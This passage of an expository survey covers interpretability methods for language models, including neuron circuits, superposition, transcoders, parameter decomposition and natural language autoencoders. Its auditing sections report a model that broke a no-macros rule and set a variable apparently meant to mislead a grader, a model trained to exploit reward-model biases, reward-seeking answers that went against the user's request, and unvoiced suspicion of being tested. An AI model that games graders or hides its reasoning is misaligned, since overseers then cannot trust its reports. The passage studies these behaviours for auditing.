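SiLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values into new coordinates would change what the layer computes. The model applies no such function to individual coordinates of the residual stream, which are what MIB compared with SAE latents.

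### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behavior on a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They measured this preference as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one.

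To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and compared the result with two reference points, the intact model and a model with every unit set to its average:

faithfulness = (circuit − all averaged) / (intact model − all averaged)

Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model, 1 when every unit's activation is replaced by its average, and 4.6 when only the units outside the circuit are replaced. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The researchers also replaced only the units in the circuit. If the circuit contains everything important, this should bring the logit difference close to 1.

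Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs treated the coordinates of each MLP's output vector as the neurons, but those coordinates have no special status either. When Arora and colleagues used the actual neurons, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

A better way of choosing neurons, called RelP, closed the remaining gap. RelP freezes parts of the model, such as attention weights and the nonlinear factor in SiLU, at their values on a given input, which leaves a linear approximation. One backward pass through that approximation estimates every neuron's effect. RelP also halves the credit where the model multiplies two quantities. In the product 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each input by its gradient would credit each with the full 6, for a total of 12. Halving gives each 3, so the credits add up to the output.

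About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. This made neuron circuits about as small and faithful as circuits built from Llama Scope latents. The comparison favored the SAEs in one respect, because a circuit could include an SAE's whole reconstruction error as a single unit. Both kinds of circuit were also tested only on MLP units, a limitation because the attention steps that carry information from the subject to the verb were left intact.

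The connections between neurons are harder to simplify. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "states". For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

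One neuron, whose label concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals, gives stronger evidence. In most of 50 similar questions, changing this neuron's activation alone could flip the top answer from the capital to the state. The edit kept the activation between zero and twice its normal value, which is far milder than clamping a latent to ten times its maximum. But the measurement covers only the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city, so we don't know what else the edit disturbed.

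### How much of a neuron's activity matters

Neurons are less sparse than SAE latents. According to the post *do we need sparsity afterall*, neurons in Gemma 2 2B exceed an activity threshold on 10–25% of tokens. Anyone who wants to interpret neurons therefore has to show that most of this activity can be ignored.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that individual neurons can be the right units. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

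They next examined how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons caused its strong activations and which later neurons those activations affected, then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the great majority of the effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. A neuron's average effect can hide the importance of such a mode. Ablating this neuron to remove the concept of Colorado could also damage text about tornadoes.

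A clustering method can sort almost anything into a few groups, so finding that neurons have few modes is not enough to show that they are special. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines in this part of the study, and the modes count as evidence only if neurons do better than these baselines.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

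- **Detection:** a language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** a language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real values recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- **Writing:** a language model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

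Telling matching passages from random text is fairly easy. The simulation test is harder and directly relevant to causation, because a description scores well only if it captures the part of the activity that the model depends on. However, the test covers only strong activations.

The sparsity result changes when other models and neurons are included. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the expert that processes every token. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same loss.

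inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. The table shows the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
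| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises steeply. These figures are compatible with the circuits of 200 neurons, because those circuits only had to choose between two forms of a verb, while here the model has to predict ordinary text. But a full account of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every one has a clear meaning.

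The router may also make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. For example, neurons in an expert that receives only legal text can fire only on legal text. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

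### Does superposition explain mixed neurons?

Cammarata goes further than these measurements, arguing in the essay that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic mixed neurons and that most neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. The argument is somewhat more interesting because Cammarata is rejecting evidence they helped find.

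The most famous mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

A second example came from a circuit in the same model, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car in superposition, as a combination of unrelated neurons that later neurons could read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a good objection, because storing a feature in superposition is useless if nothing retrieves it. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

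To find out why the last layer of InceptionV1 had looked confusing, Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture. Almost none of the last layer's neurons had been interpretable in the original model, but 99–100% were in the retrained one. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, these versions should have had more mixed neurons, but they didn't.

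In the essay's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the offshoots to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job grows by small steps. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), the essay also reports that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

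The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata notes that it varies with the weakest activation the audit includes, and warns against treating it as precise. A judge looking for a single job will also often find one, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts. One could test this by giving judges a mix of real neurons and fake ones, each fake made by combining the top passages of two unrelated neurons. If judges also found a single job for many of the fakes, the 90% figure would be weak evidence that real neurons have one job each. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test the claim.

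Other researchers were blunter. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

Defenders of superposition can also reply that an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model, so the InceptionV1 results may not carry over. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* also supports their view in theory. It describes how an MLP could compute more yes-or-no functions than it has neurons by storing the answers in superposition across those neurons. For example, 100 yes-or-no inputs form 4,950 pairs, and a layer with far fewer than 4,950 neurons might compute whether both inputs in each pair are true.

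Linsefors has worked on toy models of such computation but doubts that trained transformers do this (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because having it in both places would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons for its own computation, while the residual stream has to carry the results of all 32 layers in 4,096 dimensions.

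The toy models don't show which of these views is right. In the example described earlier, Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions. These dimensions are more like the residual stream than like neurons, because no nonlinear function is applied to them directly.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap, who did their study in the Anthropic Fellows Program, developed a test for mixed neurons that depends less on what makes a neuron fire. Suppose one neuron writes "cat" plus "car", or (1, 1), and another writes "cat" minus "car", or (1, −1). With activations of 1 and 1, they add (2, 0), which is pure "cat". With 1 and −1, they add (0, 2), which is pure "car". The layer can write either concept alone, even though each neuron writes two unrelated concepts every time it fires. This mixing can come from superposition or, as here, from two perpendicular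 features that don't line up with the neurons.

To find out what a neuron writes, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Like the logit lens, the J-lens compares a vector with the vocabulary, but it first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would transform it. This matrix is based on gradients averaged over many token positions.

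A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, far less often than one would expect if most neurons were arbitrary mixtures. But a neuron could still add a different concept at each pole. The result also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the J-lens's average, and the count might miss a second concept that the lens can't translate into words.

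The "John" neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows how looking at a neuron's output can change its apparent meaning. It is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, and the automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John, but in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w_out, and someone who interpreted w_out without checking the sign would get the neuron's meaning backwards.

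Whether this neuron has one function depends on what we want to do with it. Raising the probability of "John" in both contexts makes sense for predicting the next word. But if we ablated the neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools, we might also weaken the model's knowledge of the Gospels. A neuron can have a single readable output and still be a poor unit for changing one fact without affecting others.

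Shone and Dunlap tested whether layers use different codes by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If the code changed between layers, a vector that meant "John" when added at one layer would mean something else at another. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare the outputs of neurons in different layers.

### Causal units or readable outputs?

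The 1% figure measures what neurons write but doesn't establish whether the model depends on it. The evidence for causation comes from other experiments, such as those in which one neuron switches the answer from capital to state, or simulated activations undo most of the damage from an ablation.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap steered open models with neurons' output vectors. They chose the neurons without labeled examples, using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. The steering worked about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, though generally better than searching by keyword or similarity. The steering result is more encouraging than AxBench's for SAE latents, but like other steering results, it doesn't show that the neurons normally cause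 the behavior.

Most of this evidence also comes from strong activations and ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing Goodfire's methods on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. People most need interpretability in these cases, because the model may behave unexpectedly. What a neuron does on ordinary text may be a poor guide to what it does there.

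### From neurons to the residual stream

Even if every neuron had one clear job, features in the residual stream could still overlap. Setting aside details such as biases, the stream at a given position is an exact sum:

h = token embedding + attention outputs + Σ a_j w_j

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_j is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and the sum covers all neurons in the layers so far. By the end of Llama 3.1 8B, the sum covers about 459,000 neurons, which write into 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 vectors per dimension, so they can't all be perpendicular. Features can therefore still be in superposition in the stream even if each neuron represents a single feature. Many of the SAEs in the causal tests were trained on the stream.

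Many neurons and attention heads may also jointly produce a feature in the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the lead of "France" over other answers, and other components reduce the total lead to 5. Ablating any one of the ten leaves a lead of 4, so the answer stays the same. All ten may be readable, but changing the answer means removing at least six of them and checking what else each one does. A subspace of the residual stream can be more convenient for such an edit because it holds their combined output.

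## Could the units be parts of the computation, or descriptions in words?

An SAE describes a model's activations at one layer, but not how the model computed them or what later layers do with them. Transcoders and parameter decomposition try to describe the computation itself. Transcoders imitate the model's MLPs, and parameter decomposition splits up its weights. Natural language autoencoders still describe activations, but in English instead of as a list of latents. All of these methods have some causal evidence, though mostly from easier tests than changing one fact without changing related ones.

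### Transcoders and circuit tracing

Suppose we have an SAE on each side of an MLP and want to know how the MLP turns one feature into another. Each latent typically involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A circuit traced through all of them is either too large to read or, as *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* points out, mixes up what the MLP does on one input with what it does in general.

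A transcoder avoids this by standing in for the MLP. It turns the MLP's input x into latent strengths z just as an SAE would, but its decoder predicts the MLP's output:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Each latent therefore reads from one direction and writes to another, so it can represent a step such as reading "Dallas" and writing "Texas".

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a version called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. This shortens circuits, because one latent can do what might otherwise take a similar latent in each layer. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

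A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement would be higher on easier text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a small set of the study's own prompts.

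To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention patterns and normalization at their original values. The latents then affect one another linearly. If latent s has strength a_s, its direct effect on latent t is

a_s · w

where w measures how well what s writes lines up with what t reads, added up over all the direct paths between them. An attribution graph draws these effects as arrows. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph has three main paths to the answer "DAG". Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate latents for saying that word's first letter in the right position.

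Adding the errors back makes the outputs match the original exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence for the graph. The evidence comes from pushing latents' directions in the original model and checking whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that these changes generally matched the predictions, at least qualitatively, with some deviations. The graphs omit any influence on attention patterns. For example, the word "National" has almost no effect in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects where the model attends.

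A transcoder can also produce the right outputs by the wrong method. Suppose an MLP computes x² and the training data contains only x = 1 and x = 2. A transcoder that learned the line 3x − 2 would match both outputs exactly, but it would get the effect of a small intervention wrong, because the line's slope is 3 everywhere and the true slopes at those points are 2 and 4. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed fix called Jacobian matching, which penalizes differences in slope as well as in output during training.

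*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well these slopes match in six Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on cosine similarity than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Latents that were essentially copies of neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' score. If that holds more widely, transcoders offer little advantage over neurons in those layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that their tracing procedure also works with neurons, and Arora and colleagues later found small circuits with neurons.

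Transcoders still assume linear directions, because each latent reads along one direction and writes fixed vectors. They are also trained to be sparse, so they can split a circle into many latents, as an SAE does.

### Splitting up the weights

If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in some part of its weights, removing that part should change nothing on inputs that don't use the fact. Parameter decomposition looks for such parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all the model's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of components:

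θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

Training combines three losses:

- **Faithfulness** penalizes any difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for an input, runs the model with only those, and penalizes any change in the output.
- **Simplicity** penalizes components whose matrices have a high rank. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, reads along one direction and writes along another.

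APD takes a lot of memory and compute because every component is as large as the whole model. Researchers also have to guess how many components an input needs, and gradient-based estimates of which ones matter can be wrong.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For each input, small networks predict every piece's causal importance g_c, a number from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number m_c between g_c and 1:

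W′ = m_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + m_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with importance 0 gets a random strength from 0 to 1. The model's output has to stay the same whatever the random strengths are, and a penalty pushes the importances towards 0.

The random strengths make this stricter than an ordinary ablation. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to a token's logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant pieces at once would miss them. But with strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, they add 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, so the method has to count both as important.

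### What the toy models show

The first test used the network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can split its weight matrix into at most two parts, but APD and the stochastic method both found five, one per feature. APD's components were about 11% too short, while the stochastic method's were less than 1% off.

Bushnaq and colleagues then added a layer that copies the two-dimensional activation unchanged. The stochastic method split this layer into two pieces, the fewest possible. A transcoder could keep adding latents for narrower groups of inputs, but extra weight pieces don't help in the same way because all the pieces must add up to the real matrix.

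The evidence is weaker from another toy model, which seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD split both the model's input and output weights into about 100 components, but the stochastic method treated the output weights as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong, although they were unsure of the right answer beforehand.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), who include one of the model's creators, found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the model probably doesn't compute 100 functions. The setup had accidentally mixed other inputs into the training targets. When they removed the mixing, the model did no better than one that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest. The decomposition may still describe the weights correctly. But few of the 100 inputs are active at once, so the input weights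 would probably split into one piece per input whatever the network computed. The decomposition is therefore weak evidence that the method can find computations in superposition.

### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), tests random strengths and also searches for the combination of strengths that damages the output most. It used about 10,000 pieces for the whole model, of which about 205 mattered at an average token. Making eight times as many pieces available hardly changed the number in use, whereas transcoders kept splitting their latents as their dictionaries grew.

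Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Removing some combinations of unimportant pieces also changes the model's predictions. A 20-step search found combinations that changed them moderately, and a 160-step search found combinations that changed them almost completely.

For the same number of active units, VPD reconstructed the model's behavior better than transcoders trained in the usual way. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on the same objective.

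Some of the ablations had selective effects. The original model completes "< u , v" with ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces cut this to 0.046 and made other closing symbols more likely than ">", so the model seems to have still represented that something needed closing. Removing another piece, which spans several attention heads, greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same weight matrix had little effect.

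VPD also shows that a small circuit can seem complete when it isn't. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six pieces switched on, the probability rises to 0.895. But when Bushnaq and colleagues set all the other pieces to the most damaging strengths they could find, it fell below 0.0005. A circuit optimized to withstand such searches had 150 pieces. The six are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the computations that favor other words. An ordinary test, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero or an average, could easily miss this.

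The researchers also edited by hand a piece that is active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete the emoticon with "o". This worked, with some side effects. Compared with the hand edit, LoRA fine-tuning on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less but the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favorable case.

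VPD assumes only that the model needs few parts of its weights at a time, not that activations are sparse sums of directions. Each part still reads along a single direction, so someone has to group parts to recover a mechanism with more dimensions. The main weakness is scale, since Llama 3.1 8B, a common test model for SAEs, is more than 100 times larger than the model VPD decomposed.

### Turning activations into text

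Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have no dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to produce the original activation h. Both train to reduce the error:

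‖h − R(text)‖²

Here R(text) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but gradients can't pass through the verbalizer's choice of words. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some early runs without that step produced garbled text, even as the reconstruction of the activations kept improving. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 30% to 40% of the variance after fine-tuning and 60% to 80% by the end of training.

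### Steering by editing the text

To intervene with an NLA, a researcher edits the description, reconstructs both versions, and steers along the difference:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

In one test, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which it normally rhymed with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description at the end of the first line. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd. The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

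In another test, which avoids that problem, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Steering at a single token, with "reward" changed to "penalty" in the description, made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward.

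That is plausible, but a random vector is a weak control. A "penalty" direction might make the model follow the user's instructions more carefully in general. One could test this by rewarding odd numbers when the user also asks for an odd number. If the edit changes the model's belief about the reward, odd answers should become less common. The original behavior was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

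### NLAs in audits

The most useful results so far come from auditing. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before any obvious clue in the prompt. Researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

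Researchers also used an NLA to audit another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one task, the model used a macro even though the instructions had ruled macros out, and it set a variable to indicate that it hadn't used one. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the variable was meant to mislead a grader, but the model's output never mentioned this purpose.

In a more controlled test, AI agents audited a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA could work out the root cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. But the NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases, and the output of an NLA at a later layer never mentioned reward models.

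The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on fabricated documents about these biases. It may therefore have supplied some of the explanation from memory instead of reading it from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor looking for leads, but it weakens the claim that the activation contained the explanation. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help to show how much of the explanation came from memory.

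NLA descriptions also suggest that models sometimes suspect a test without saying so. On seven of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, although Opus 4.6 never voiced a suspicion. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised these rates, and steering it away lowered them. So changing the activations changes the descriptions, but the rates don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

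### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

The training rewards a description for leading to the right activation, whether or not the description is true. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same activation for any mention of a Korean king, the verbalizer gets almost no penalty for naming the wrong king. In a real example, the verbalizer described a passage on Korean history as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that the passage didn't mention.

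False claims of this kind were common, and as reconstruction improved, their rate stayed about the same. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims were more often true when they were about general themes or when they recurred at several tokens.

Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly. This is good evidence that the two copies did not develop a private code in which words lose their ordinary meaning.

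A claim about what the model is thinking, such as that it suspects a test, is harder to check than a claim about the passage, because we can read the passage but have no such record of the model's thoughts. The initial fine-tuning may make this worse. The prompt for the summaries asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about, so the verbalizer first learned to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts. Such an account is best treated as a hypothesis until an intervention or independent evidence supports it.

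### How the three compare

| | Transcoders | Parameter decomposition | Natural language autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about geometry | Sparse latents that read and write along fixed directions | Weights are a sum of rank-one pieces, with few needed at once | No fixed directions, but errors measured by ordinary distance |
| Hypothesis needed in advance | No, but each graph needs a chosen prompt and output | No, but each circuit needs a chosen prompt and output | No |
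| Causal tests | Pushing latents and comparing the effects with the graph | Removing pieces in random and worst-case combinations; one edit by hand | Steering with edited text in two examples |
| Models studied | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and others | Toy models and a language model with 67 million parameters | Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |

DAS requires researchers to choose a variable before training. These methods don't, so researchers can use them to find hypotheses that nobody had thought of. NLAs make the weakest assumptions about geometry and work on the largest models, but they have the least causal evidence. Parameter decomposition has been tested with the strictest ablations, but only in a very small language model.

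These studies didn't use RAVEL or MIB, so it isn't clear how any of their methods would compare with SAEs or DAS at changing a single fact. The test would be simple to set up for an NLA. A researcher could change "France" to "Japan" in the description of an activation for Paris, steer with the difference, and check whether the model still gives French as the language spoken there.
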